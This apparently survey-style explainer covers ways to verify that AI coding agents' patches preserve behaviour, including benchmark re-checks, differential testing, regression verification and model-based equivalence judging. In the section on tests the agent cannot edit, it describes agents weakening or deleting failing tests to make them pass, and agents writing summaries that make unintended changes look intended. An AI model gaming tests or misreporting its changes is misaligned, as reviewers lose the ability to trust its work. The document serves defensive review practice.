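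Wang and colleagues then used PatchDiff, their tool for generating tests that distinguish two patches, and found that the agent's patch behaved differently from the developers' fix in 29.6% of cases. About 83% of these patches had shown no fault when run against all the project's tests. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so the researchers inspected 77 of the patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 broke something unrelated to the request. One patch was supposed to stop a geometry function from wrongly rejecting ordinary points, but it switched off the check altogether in the affected mode, so the function also accepted points it should have rejected.

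In 27% of the inspected patches, the difference arose because the agent changed behaviour that the developers had left alone, and in only 5% because it omitted a change that the developers made. A reviewer should therefore look for additions that the request did not call for, even when all the tests pass.

Later work found higher error rates, but with different samples and checks.

| Source | Passing patches examined | Further check | Result |
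|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | All the project's tests | 7.8% failed |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | Generated comparison tests | 29.6% behaved differently |
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | 584, on 26 tasks with weak tests | Additional tests | 15.7% were wrong |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | 11,041 | Additional tests | 19.8% failed |

The UTBoost figure comes only from tasks already known to have weak tests, so it would be lower across the whole benchmark. UTBoost also found weak tests in SWE-bench Lite, another selection of tasks from the same benchmark. In one Lite task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test removed values from both inputs at once, so a patch could pass it and still crash when only one input had missing values, and one patch did.

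SWE-ABS covers patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and its stronger tests cut the leader's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. Language models wrote those tests with access to the developers' fix. The researchers tried to remove requirements specific to that fix, but the tests may still have rejected some valid alternatives. The search for untested code is limited to the function or class that the patch edits, so it could find a gap in the tests of parse_amount but would not examine the import.

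### What maintainers still reject

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether projects would accept patches that pass the benchmark. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' passing patches.

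Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and only "breaks other code" refers to regressions, so the rejected half is not a regression rate. "Core functionality" means that the patch failed to resolve the request or had bugs, while "code quality" covers problems such as wordy code and departures from the project's standards. METR's examples include a patch that broke other code despite passing the benchmark's tests, so maintainers caught at least one regression that those tests missed.

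The maintainers worked without the project's usual automated checks, and the agents could not revise their patches after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that newer models might do better or worse.

### Tests the agent cannot edit

A before-and-after comparison is valid only if both runs use the same tests. An agent that can edit the tests can make a failing run pass by weakening, skipping or deleting the tests that fail. The comparison should therefore use tests that the agent could not change. SWE-bench hides its grading tests from the model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine removes a patch's edits to test files before grading the patch. On an ordinary project, a reviewer can run the base version's tests on the patched program. Shared set-up code, test settings and stand-ins for other services need the same protection, because an edit to any of them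 can change a test's result even when the test itself is unchanged.

Some edits to tests are legitimate, and the reviewer can judge them separately from the code:

1. Run the base version's tests on the patched program and list the failures.
2. For each failure, compare the old expected result with the statement of what the request was meant to change. Accept a new expected result only where the request calls for it.
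3. Run the revised and new tests on both versions. A test of requested behaviour should fail on the base version and pass with the patch, while a test of preserved behaviour should pass on both.

Suppose one of the shop's tests checked that a blank discount box gave an error, and another checked that the import rejected a row without an amount. If the agent changed the first test to expect a discount of zero, the reviewer should accept the edit because the developer asked for that behaviour. If it changed the second to expect a payment of zero, the reviewer should reject the edit because the regression would then look like a requirement.

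If a patch renames a function, old tests that use the former name will fail before they check anything. The reviewer can accept an edit that updates the name in those tests, provided the expected results stay the same.

New tests from an agent may also be flaky. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) searched test code for patterns that often cause flakiness and flagged agents' tests more often than people's, with average rates of 0.435 and 0.301. Agents' tests used unpredictable values and files on disk more often. The rates count suspicious patterns, not confirmed flaky tests. Running a new test several times before adding it to the suite takes little effort and could prevent false alarms on later patches.

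## How can behaviour that no test covers be compared before and after the change?

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares what they do. Someone still has to supply the input, but the base version's behaviour serves as the expected result. For example, none of the shop's tests loads a bank-file row without an amount, but the base version correctly rejects one, so a reviewer can check whether the changed version does too. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes the method as a way to fill the gap left by ordinary test cases, which could not keep up with Google's billions of lines of code.

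In the shop, the reviewer would give each version its own copy of the same database, load the same bank file into both, and compare the payments tables. If a row in the bank file has no amount, the patched version's table has an extra payment of zero.

The comparison can reveal a difference in behaviour only if it uses an input that triggers that difference. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that finding such an input is undecidable in general, meaning no procedure can do it for every pair of programs. Any practical search can therefore miss a difference.

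### Recording what the program does now

A characterization test records what a program currently does, whether or not that is right. ploeh blog's *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) quotes a recipe for writing one from the programmer Michael Feathers. Applied to the bank-file import, it goes like this:

1. Write a test that loads a file with one blank row into the base version.
2. Have the test expect something certainly false, such as 99 recorded payments.
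3. Run it. The failure message gives the real number, which is zero.
4. Change the test to expect zero payments.
5. Repeat with other inputs.

This test fails on the agent's version because the import records one payment. However, the test's expected result must come from the base version. If the agent writes the test after its edit and runs it on the patched program, step 3 gives one payment, and the finished test passes only while the fault remains.

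Feathers argues in *Characterization Testing* that a system in production becomes, in a way, its own specification. He recalls fixing a bug early in his career, after which users complained that they had depended on the behaviour he removed. An odd-looking recorded result should therefore be preserved until someone decides it is a mistake.

Understand Legacy Code's *What's the difference between Regression Tests, Characterization Tests, and Approval Tests?* treats golden master, snapshot and approval tests as other names for the same idea. The recorded result can be a whole file, such as a printed receipt, and a person approves it again whenever it changes. Someone who approves fifty changed receipts at once may well approve a regression by mistake.

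A recorded result can still be used after the base version is gone, but it goes out of date when a library or a tax rate changes. Running both versions side by side avoids that problem.

### Replaying real inputs

Characterization tests still depend on somebody thinking of the blank row. Replaying recorded traffic takes the inputs from real use. The shop could save a month of incoming checkout forms and bank files, feed them to both versions, and compare the responses and the stored data.

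The replay must not charge customers a second time, so the shop has to replace the payment company and other outside services with stand-ins. The recordings also contain personal data, which the shop has to remove or protect.

Some differences will be noise, such as new order numbers and timestamps. Running the base version twice on the same input reveals these, because the patch cannot have caused any difference between those two runs. If the comparison then ignores the fields that differed, it will also miss real regressions in them.

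Stored data can make one difference look like many. Once the patched import has recorded a payment of zero, the old and new versions run every later report in the replay on different data. Restoring the same database before each input keeps the comparisons independent, but it hides faults that build up over several inputs. As a compromise, a reviewer can restore it before each day of traffic.

### What 3,000 clean replays establish

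Suppose the replay turns up no differences outside D, the situations that the request was meant to change. Let p be the share of real inputs outside D on which the two versions differ. If the n replayed inputs are independent random draws, the chance that none of them shows a difference is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

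because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. With 3,000 clean replays, the bound is 0.1%.

An upper bound of one error in 1,000 may not be low enough. A shop that handles 50,000 payments a month could get 50 of them wrong. If one bank row in 10,000 has no amount, a random sample of 3,000 rows has a 74% chance of missing every such row. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean replays.

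The inputs must also be independent, and 3,000 rows from a single bank file are not. If one bank's software leaves amounts blank and no other bank's does, the result depends on whether the sample includes a file from that bank. The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the sample, so files from March do not cover a batch of refunds that a bank sends only in December.

The formula also doesn't apply to inputs that somebody chose on purpose. Testing twenty inputs aimed at the edited line may well find the blank row sooner than testing 3,000 random ones, but if it finds nothing, it gives no estimate of p.

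### Aiming tests at the edited lines

Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, use a language model to write such tests for Python pull requests. Their tool runs each test on both versions and counts a behavioural difference in any of three cases:

- One version stops with an error and the other does not.
- Both stop with errors, but of different types.
- Neither stops with an error, but their outputs differ.

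On blank text, parse_amount meets the first condition. The tool ignores incidental details such as timestamps. It also reruns each test and discards it as flaky if either version's result changes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss differences that affect neither the output nor the errors. A test of the bank-file import would therefore have to print the payments table to reveal the extra payment.

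The model first needs a route to the edited code. If the edit is in a private function, which outside code is not supposed to call, DiffTestGen follows the call graph backwards until it reaches public functions. It keeps the shortest route from each public function and gives the model the five shortest of those, with documentation for the public functions where they start. In marshmallow, a data conversion library, this search found that a test could reach the private function _run_validator by calling validate.

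DiffTestGen tests the edited function directly if it is already public. Python programmers mark private functions with a leading underscore, so parse_amount would normally count as public. The tool would then probably find that blank text used to raise an error and now gives zero, which seems to be what the request asks for. If the function were called _parse_amount, the search would continue to its callers and could lead the model to the import. For an application like the shop, it makes sense to start from the checkout form and the import, whatever the functions are called.

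After each round, the tool measures how much of the edit a test has run:

union coverage = (changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new version) / (all changed lines in both versions).

DiffTestGen counts changed lines in both versions because deleted lines exist only in the old one. Suppose the agent replaced the line of parse_amount that raises the error with a line that returns 0. A test with "12.50" runs neither line and scores 0/2, while a test with blank text runs both and scores 2/2. If lines remain uncovered, DiffTestGen selects the earlier test that came closest to them, labels the code to show what has and hasn't run, and prompts the model to write more tests. It stops when coverage reaches 100% or no longer rises. For parse_amount, this would guide the model towards a test with blank text.

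DiffTestGen exposed a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four Python libraries. Hu and colleagues used 439 of these pull requests to compare DiffTestGen with Testora, the tool described in Pradel's *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (2025), and to try each of their two additions separately. All the rows below use GPT-5-mini.

| Method | Tests written | Pull requests with a difference | Union coverage |
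|---|---|---|---|
| Testora | 14,129 | 251 (57%) | 77.1% |
| Testora, asked for more tests | 66,948 | 277 (63%) | 80.7% |
| Testora with coverage feedback | 14,988 | 261 (59%) | 80.7% |
| Testora with access information | 14,120 | 330 (75%) | 85.8% |
| DiffTestGen (both additions) | 15,055 | 350 (80%) | 92.7% |

Most of the gain comes from telling the model how to reach the code, which helped much more than writing nearly five times as many tests. One pull request to Keras, a deep-learning library, changed a single line, but every test from both versions of Testora crashed because the model did not know where to import the function from.

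The tool considers only pull requests that edit at most three source files, and it measures only Python code. All four projects are libraries with documented public functions, so the tool may do worse on an application with little documentation. Checking a pull request took about 16 minutes and cost about four US cents.

Most pull requests are meant to change behaviour, so the 78.2% is not a regression rate. In 69 of the 439 pull requests, no method in the comparison found any difference. Many of those only reorganised code or added type annotations, so there may have been no difference to find.

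### Comparing a difference with the stated purpose

Deciding whether a difference is a fault is an instance of the test oracle problem, which Barr, Harman and colleagues describe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Comparing the outputs does not show where D ends.

Testora uses the text of the pull request to draw that line. A language model writes tests for the edited functions, and the tool runs them on both versions and shortens any test that shows a difference. The model then receives the test, both outputs, the function's documentation, and the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. It answers five questions:

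1. Is the difference noteworthy, or only a matter of formatting or the wording of an error?
2. Could randomness explain it?
3. Does the test use only public functions?
4. Does it pass inputs that the documentation allows?
5. Does the difference match what the developer intended?

Testora reports a difference as unintended only if it is noteworthy, not random, produced by public functions with permitted inputs, and contrary to the developer's intention.

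Pradel gives two examples from SciPy, a library for scientific computing. One pull request was supposed to let an entropy function accept more kinds of array. For the same list of numbers, the function returned 2.3588 before the change and 2.5285 after it, and Testora correctly reported the difference as unintended. Another pull request was supposed to make a logarithm function more precise. Its result changed only at the sixteenth decimal place, and Testora classified the change as intended.

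Across several batches of pull requests, Testora found 19 regressions that the projects' own checks had missed, along with 11 cases where a change fixed a bug by accident. Pradel reported the 13 regressions that still existed. The developers confirmed ten and had fixed eight of those by March 2025. They did not fix another because it was unlikely to matter in practice.

The judging step is much less reliable than these finds suggest. Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand, 25 of them as unintended. GPT-4o-mini recognised 15 of the 25 (60% recall) and raised about 11 false alarms (58% precision). With a single question about the developer's intention, it recognised roughly 23 (91% recall) but raised more than 70 false alarms (24% precision).

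Pradel prefers the five questions because they give a better balance. A reviewer deciding whether to admit a patch might prefer the single question, since a missed regression usually does more harm than a few minutes lost to a false alarm. The larger GPT-4o was more precise with five questions, at 69%, but identified only 40% of the unintended differences. These models are all old now, and newer ones may be more accurate.

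Hu and colleagues applied the same classifier to the 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen had found a difference. The classifier flagged seven as regressions, and a manual check confirmed five. They tried at most five tests per pull request and did not inspect the ones that the classifier passed, so the true number of regressions could be higher.

The fourth question could lead Testora to dismiss the difference for the blank row, even though the import does send blank text to parse_amount. This would happen if the documentation of parse_amount says that it accepts text containing a number, because blank text would then not be a permitted input.

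Relying on the description is also risky when the coding agent wrote it. An agent that has made the broader edit may summarise it as "parse_amount now returns zero for blank text", which makes the import's new behaviour look intended. The comparison should use the developer's original request, because the agent wrote its summary to fit the patch.

### Tests built to fail on the change

Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, distinguish hardening tests, which pass today and guard against later changes, from catching tests, which expose a fault in a change before it goes live. A just-in-time test first becomes available when a developer submits the change, and it must be ready before a person starts the review. They estimate that this allows around eight hours in practice. DiffTestGen's 16 minutes would fit easily within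 that time.

Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, built two systems that write tests to pass on the base version and fail on the change. The intent-aware system works in four steps:

1. A language model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary.
2. The model lists ways in which an attempt at that purpose could go wrong.
3. For each risk, the system plants a matching fault in the base version, as in mutation testing, and writes a test that passes without the fault and fails with it.
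4. It runs these tests on the actual change and keeps those that fail.

The intent-unaware system, which Meta calls "dodgy diff", skips the first two steps. It treats the change itself as the planted fault and looks for any test whose result differs between the two versions.

Becker and colleagues generated 22,126 tests, but only 2,432 came from these two systems. The rest came from older methods included for comparison.

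| Method | Tests | Pass on base, fail on change | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests left over from another system | 13,001 | 0.2% | Not given |
| Written for the base version | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Written for the base version, must add coverage | 1,440 | 0.9% | Not given |
| Written for the base version using planted faults | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Intent-unaware | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
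| Intent-aware | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Showing the generator the change made little difference on its own, since the intent-unaware system barely beat the simplest method that worked from the base version. Working out what could go wrong helped more, nearly doubling the share of changes with a test whose result differed between the versions.

Most of those tests had failed for uninteresting reasons, such as an unrealistic stand-in for another part of the program or a deliberate change in behaviour. Language models and fixed rules scored each failure, and people reviewed the promising ones. The scores cut the reviewers' workload by about 70%.

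Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a real fault, and four of these faults would have led to serious failures in production. (One passage of the paper gives seven, but its 19.5% success rate matches eight.) The November comparison behind most of the table came later, so dividing the eight faults by the 22,126 tests would not give a meaningful yield. Meta had also selected changes that a predictor rated as risky, and nobody knows how many faults the tests missed.

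The other 33 messages were false alarms, but engineers took only a few minutes to dismiss each one. Each message described the old and new behaviour, for example that an expression used to be true and is now false. Engineers only had to say whether the change was expected, without reading a test.

The wording of that question would decide the outcome in the shop. The developer might well agree that parse_amount should now return zero for blank text, thinking of the checkout, but would almost certainly say no if asked whether the import should now record a payment of zero for a row without an amount.

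### Security patches, where the wanted change is easier to state

In a security patch, D is usually the set of inputs that trigger the vulnerability. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses the vulnerable program as the reference for every input that does not crash it. In one of its examples, the program converts a name into a number and uses that number as a position in a list. If the number is too large, the program writes outside the list. A faulty patch stops the crash and passes the project's tests, but it does so by rejecting every valid name. Running both versions on any valid name exposes the fault, because the vulnerable program creates a file and the patched one does not.

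DeepDiff looks for such inputs automatically. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both versions and proposes an input, the path it would take through each version, and the difference that should result. Another model call turns the proposal into a file that the programs can read. The tool discards the file if it crashes the vulnerable program. Otherwise it runs both versions, records the values that the affected function writes to its variables, and compares the records.

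Sarker and Lahiri tested DeepDiff on 251 incorrect and 134 correct patches for memory faults in C and C++ projects. Running the inputs without comparing the code before and after each patch caught 6% of the incorrect patches, because it revealed only new crashes and failed builds. With the comparison, DeepDiff caught 64%, but it also flagged 18% of the correct patches.

| Source of the inputs | Incorrect patches caught | Correct patches flagged |
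|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| Model given the vulnerability and the code | 46% | 16% |
| Model's proposals for the patch under test | 64% | 18% |
| Model's proposals for every patch in the data set | 71% | 30% |
| Proposals for the patch under test, with strong evidence required | 62% | 13% |

The model helps mainly by supplying better inputs, which raise the share caught from 10% to 64%. It can also filter the results. In the last row, a patch counts as suspect only if at least one proposal includes an explanation of how the program's externally visible behaviour would change. This removes more than a quarter of the false alarms and lowers the share caught by only two percentage points.

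When the model read the code without running anything, its proposals flagged 79% of the incorrect patches and 19% of the correct ones. But when DeepDiff ran the usable inputs made from those proposals, only 65% produced a recorded difference. Running the input gives the reviewer a case to inspect instead of an unchecked prediction.

Many of the false alarms were real differences that the developers had wanted. One official patch fixed a crash that occurred when a function returned zero. It also made the program stop on negative results, although it had previously continued without crashing. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to limitations of their comparison.

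A larger share of DeepDiff's warnings will probably be false in ordinary use, where most patches are sound. If 50 of 1,000 patches were faulty, and DeepDiff flagged 64% of the faulty patches and 18% of the sound ones, it would catch 32 faulty patches and flag 171 sound ones. About one warning in six would be correct, or about one in five with the stricter filter. DeepDiff may still be worth using if each warning comes with an input that a person can check in minutes.

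The incorrect patches were also artificial, since Sarker and Lahiri made them by altering the developers' fixes, for example by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one. Real agents may make different mistakes. DeepDiff also monitors only the affected function, so for parse_amount it could detect that the error had become a zero, but not the payment that the import then records.

When DeepDiff finds an input on which the two versions behave differently, this proves that the behaviour changed, but the change may not be a fault. When it finds no such input, the versions may still differ on inputs it did not try.

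### Which caller was supposed to change?

For the agent's edit to parse_amount, one blank value separates the two versions. What it shows depends on where the reviewer enters it.

| Where the blank value goes | Base version | Agent's edit | Did the developer ask for this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly into parse_amount | Error | 0 | Unclear |
| The discount box at checkout | Error | Order completed, discount of 0 | Yes |
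| The amount in a bank-file row | Row rejected | Payment of 0 recorded | No |
| The same bank file, followed by the nightly report | Row not counted | Row counted as a payment | No |
| The refund form | Blank discarded | Blank discarded | No difference |

The developer asked for a blank discount box at checkout to be treated as zero. This request isn't enough to judge the first row of the table, because it refers to a place in the shop rather than a function. It is enough to judge the checkout and the import, because the developer asked for a change at checkout and didn't mention the import.

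With the narrower edit, the same inputs show a difference only at the checkout.

The developer might still want the import to change, perhaps because the bank uses blank amounts for cancelled payments and the shop needs a record of them. The reviewer should ask before admitting the broader edit. Either way, the blank bank row should become a permanent test, with the developer's chosen result as its expected value.

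## Can it be proved that the rest of the program is unchanged?

Thousands of replays that show no difference only put an upper limit on how often two versions differ. A proof of equivalence covers every input, but only within a model of the program, which is a precise description of what the code reads, computes and changes. If the model leaves something out, such as another company's server, the proof doesn't cover it.

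In *Regression Verification*, Strichman and Godlin proposed proving that each new version of a program is equal to the previous one. They argued that programmers on large projects rarely write formal specifications because describing what code should do can be as hard as writing it. The old version can serve as the specification instead. In a later journal paper, also titled *Regression verification*, they add that the problem splits naturally into smaller ones and that the similarity of the versions helps with loops. One drawback is that a new version proved equal to the old one keeps its bugs. If the old version recorded some payments twice, a perfect proof would confirm that the new version still does.

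### Turning two versions into one question

The usual method joins both versions into a single program:

1. Choose any input x.
2. Run the base version on x and call the result a.
3. Run the changed version on x and call the result b.
4. Check that a = b.

Any stored data that the code reads counts as part of x. A tool translates the joined program into a formula and gives it to a solver, which searches for an x that satisfies

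a = P(x) and b = P′(x) and a ≠ b.

A solution to the formula is an input on which the versions differ. If the solver proves that none exists, the versions agree on every input the formula covers.

For the agent's edit to parse_amount, the solver returns blank text as an input x on which the two versions differ. If the reviewer assumes that x is not blank, the solver finds no such input. The two versions are therefore conditionally equivalent, meaning they give the same result whenever the condition holds.

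### Leaving out the unchanged functions

A formula for a whole program would be enormous, so tools replace unchanged functions with placeholders called uninterpreted functions. The solver assumes only that equal inputs to such a function give equal outputs. For example, both versions of parse_amount send "12.50" to the same conversion code, so the solver can treat the results as equal without analysing the conversion. The inputs must include any shared variables that the function reads, and the outputs must include any that it writes.

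Sayedoff and Strichman (2022) explain in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* that the Regression Verification Tool (RVT) works upwards through the call graph. It starts with functions that call no others, tries to prove the old and new versions of each equal, and replaces the proven pairs with placeholders before moving on to their callers. It can't replace a function whose behaviour has changed, so it would have to keep the code of parse_amount when it checks the checkout, the import and the refund form.

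SymDiff, a Microsoft tool, also compares programs one procedure at a time. It works on an intermediate language called Boogie, so it can compare programs written in C, C# or x86 machine code once another program has translated them into Boogie (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, *SymDiff*, 2012).

Placeholders can cause false alarms. *Regression Verification using Impact Summaries* (Backes, Person and colleagues) gives the example of a function that adds four to any number divisible by four, then calls a second function to test whether the result is even. An edit makes it add two instead. The result is still even, so the two versions always agree. SymDiff, however, replaces the evenness test with a placeholder, which receives different numbers in the two versions and may therefore return different answers, so SymDiff reports a difference that doesn't exist. A proof of equality from such a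 tool is reliable, but a reported difference needs checking, which a reviewer can do by running both versions on the solver's input.

### Comparing the versions path by path

Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of actual values and records the condition for taking each path and its result. Person applied this technique to successive versions of a program in *Differential symbolic execution*. Person and Dwyer explain in *Generalized Abstract Symbolic Summaries* that the motivation is the necessary imprecision of comparing source text, which leads developers to recheck far more than a small change requires.

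The summaries for parse_amount have two paths each.

| Condition | Base version | Agent's edit |
|---|---|---|
| The text is blank | Error | 0 |
| The text is not blank | Result of the conversion | Result of the conversion |

The bottom row is the proof that the versions are equal on non-blank text, and the top row gives the exact condition under which they differ. This condition is more useful than a single failing input because it shows how far the difference extends.

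The number of paths grows quickly, however. In another example from Backes and colleagues, one condition on x decides how a variable a changes, and a separate condition on y decides how b changes, which creates four paths. If an edit affects only the condition on x, then y and b are irrelevant to the comparison. Their method uses program slicing to find the affected statements, removes the unaffected parts from both summaries, and compares what remains. They prove that this gives the same answer as comparing the full summaries, up to a chosen limit on the number of loop repetitions. In preliminary tests on C programs, it reduced both the size of the queries sent to the solver and the time needed to answer them.

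### From parse_amount to its callers

Since the two versions of parse_amount behave the same on all non-blank text, any caller that never passes blank text also behaves as before. The solver can check whether each caller ever passes blank text.

| Caller | Can it pass blank text? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund form | No, it discards blank entries | Preserved |
| Bank-file import | Yes, from a row without an amount | Row rejected before, payment of 0 after |
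| Checkout | Yes, from a blank discount box | Error before, discount of 0 after |

For the import, the solver returns a row whose amount is blank. This alone doesn't prove a regression, because a caller might reject a zero just as it rejects an error. The tool still has to compare the whole import on that row, which shows the extra payment.

For the refund form, the proof shows that the warning from both the call graph and slicing was a false alarm. If the form discarded empty text but accepted a single space, and parse_amount treated that space as blank, the solver would return the space as a counterexample, revealing a gap that a person could easily overlook.

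The checkout differs too, but the developer asked for that difference. Strichman and Godlin left the user to decide whether each difference was a bug or a legitimate change, and noted that a single edit can produce an exponential number of examples. They planned to let users describe the allowed changes instead. For the shop, the description would be D, the checkouts with a blank discount box. The solver would then search only outside D, and the narrower edit would pass.

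Even without legitimate changes, the number of failures can be overwhelming. Lahiri, Sinha and Hawblitzel (2016) describe using SymDiff to check Microsoft's .NET compiler by comparing the machine code that different versions produced. They had to deal with thousands of failures, and the same alarm could appear in hundreds of test programs.

### What these proofs leave out

Because equivalence is also undecidable in general, a tool sometimes has to stop without an answer, often because of loops. RVT turns each loop into a function that calls itself, assumes the inner calls return the same results in both versions, and then tries to prove that the outer calls do too. This works well if both versions make the same inner calls. Sayedoff and Strichman give an example where they don't, using two functions that compute Fibonacci numbers. For the fourth number, one function calls itself for the third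 and second, while the other calls itself for the second and first. Their extension expands one of the calls until the calls in both versions match. No expansion can make the calls match when one function adds up a list from the front and the other from the back, although both give the same total.

Other tools limit the number of repetitions they check, so a proof for bank files of up to three rows does not rule out a fault that begins with the fourth.

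RVT's usual form of equivalence also applies only when both versions finish, so the proof could still succeed if a patch made the import run forever on some file. *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures* (Godlin and Strichman, 2008) provides a separate rule for proving that two versions finish on the same inputs.

*Verifying Procedural Programs via Constrained Rewriting Induction* (2014) points out that placeholders (uninterpreted functions) require deterministic programs. Outside services break this assumption. For example, the shop's accounting service might accept a payment on one attempt and report that it is busy on the next. A proof could still show that both versions of the program send the same messages whenever they receive the same replies.

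Concurrency raises a similar problem, because the proof by Backes and colleagues covers only sequential programs. Suppose a patch stores the latest discount in a variable that all checkouts share. The old and new versions may behave the same when customers check out one at a time, but two customers checking out at once could get each other's discounts.

The nightly report's code hasn't changed, so given the same payments table, both versions print the same number. The difference appears only if the import, the database and the report are analysed as one program in the proof. Most of the agent studies above also use Python, but these tools were developed mainly for C and similar languages.

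### Type and interface checks

A type checker takes much less work than an equivalence proof, but it proves much less. If parse_amount takes text and returns a number, the checker can confirm that every call it can analyse supplies text and uses the result as a number. This also covers every input, but it guarantees only that the result is a number, not that it is the same number as before.

An interface-compatibility check compares the functions that two versions offer to other code, including their names, parameters and types. It can warn about a removed function even when all the callers are in other people's programs.

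| Edit to parse_amount | Type check | Interface comparison | Equivalence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renames it and updates every caller in the shop | Passes | Finds the missing name | Passes, once the tool matches the names |
| Returns text instead of a number | Fails | Finds the new type | Finds a difference |
| Returns 0 for blank text | Passes | Passes | Finds a difference |
| Returns pence instead of pounds | Passes | Passes | Finds a difference |

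Neither quick check covers the order of results, the contents of a database, the speed of the program or, in most languages, the errors a function can raise. Java is a partial exception. If parse_amount declares an error that callers must handle, and the agent removes both the error and its declaration, the import's code for handling it may no longer compile, but if the agent leaves the declaration in place, everything compiles. In languages where types are optional, a type checker may also skip code without them.

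These checks are worth running on every patch because they take little effort. But passing them is almost no evidence that a patch is free of faults like the one in the import.

### When a language model gives its opinion

A language model can classify two programs as equivalent or not by reading their code. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would score 50%.

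| Pairs | o3-mini | Best of the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Python, renamed variables | 88.2% | 91.5% |
| x86-64 assembly, heavily optimised | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Python, different algorithms | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| Python, different algorithms and renamed variables | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| C, with some code removed | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| CUDA (programs for graphics processors) | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| All pairs | 78.0% | 78.0% |

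The models tended to call programs different when they only looked different. On the CUDA pairs, o3-mini correctly identified 27.5% of the equivalent pairs and 90.5% of the inequivalent ones. The second figure may overstate how well it would catch a fault in a small change, because the two programs in each inequivalent CUDA pair came from different sources, which makes them easier to tell apart than two versions that differ by one faulty line.

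A small follow-up test supports this concern. Li and colleagues took a pair of CUDA programs that o3-mini had correctly judged equivalent and separately removed two commands that make parallel threads wait for one another. The model called both faulty versions equivalent to the original, but corrected itself after a hint about the missing commands.

All 17 models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better. The labels may contain errors, because some of the "equivalent" Python programs had only passed a programming contest's tests. Even a more accurate model's answer couldn't rule out a difference, because it isn't a proof.

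*Beyond Compilation* (2026) compares a model's grades with proofs, using mathematical statements rather than programs. GPT-5.2 graded how faithfully other models had translated ordinary mathematical language into Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected another's. The paper reports that Lean proved the two translations equivalent in nine of the ten. One pair was identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 scored one copy 10 and the other 2.

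### Proofs that a checker accepts

Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote the proofs for those nine pairs, but nobody has to trust the agents, because a fixed checker verified each step. Before doing so, the checker inserted the original statements itself, so the agents couldn't make the task easier by altering them.

Models don't always produce a proof. In *SemantEq* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to prove equivalences between mathematical statements in Lean, which requires proving that each statement implies the other. Of 4,088 implications, the model left 340 unproved, and another 62 proofs failed under the version of Lean used for the final check. A missing proof doesn't show that two statements differ, because the model may have failed to find one that exists.

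Work on compilers is closer to ordinary software. A compiler translates programs into another language, and proving it correct means showing that the translation preserves the programs' behaviour. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, developed such a proof for one step of the CertiCoq compiler. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the proofs, but rarely had to help with the reasoning. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a larger project, in which coding agents working in parallel ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

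In *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026), a Qwen model rewrites existing Lean proofs to make them shorter and faster to check. The system keeps a rewrite only if it is an improvement and every required version of Lean accepts it. The final proofs for 60 problems passed all 127 required checks. This admission rule works because a rewrite has to preserve only the theorem's statement, which stays fixed.

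Someone would first have to write such a statement for the shop. The agent that edited parse_amount could prove that the function behaves as before on all non-blank text. A checker would rightly accept the proof, but the import would still record payments of zero. The reviewer can leave the proof's steps to the checker, but still has to read the theorem and check whether it covers the import.

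## Can the agent, a second model or a human reviewer do the check by reading?

Somebody usually reads the patch, whether the agent that wrote it, a second model or a person. If reading were reliable enough, a project could skip much of the work of running two versions side by side or proving them equal. BOBA-BENCH provides the most direct measurements of how reliably models judge patches by reading, because its hidden tests show whether each verdict was right.

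### The agent's own checks

Agents in BOBA-BENCH nearly always run tests before submitting, but a passing run is very little evidence that the submission is correct. Cuadron and Gupta examined 55,487 submissions and found that 8.3% of those that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. More than half of the missed mistakes (59%) came after a passing run.

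They attribute this to agents testing what they wrote instead of what the request asked for. If an agent overlooks a requirement, it leaves that requirement out of both the code and the tests. The agent that edited parse_amount would probably test that blank text gives zero, and the test would pass.

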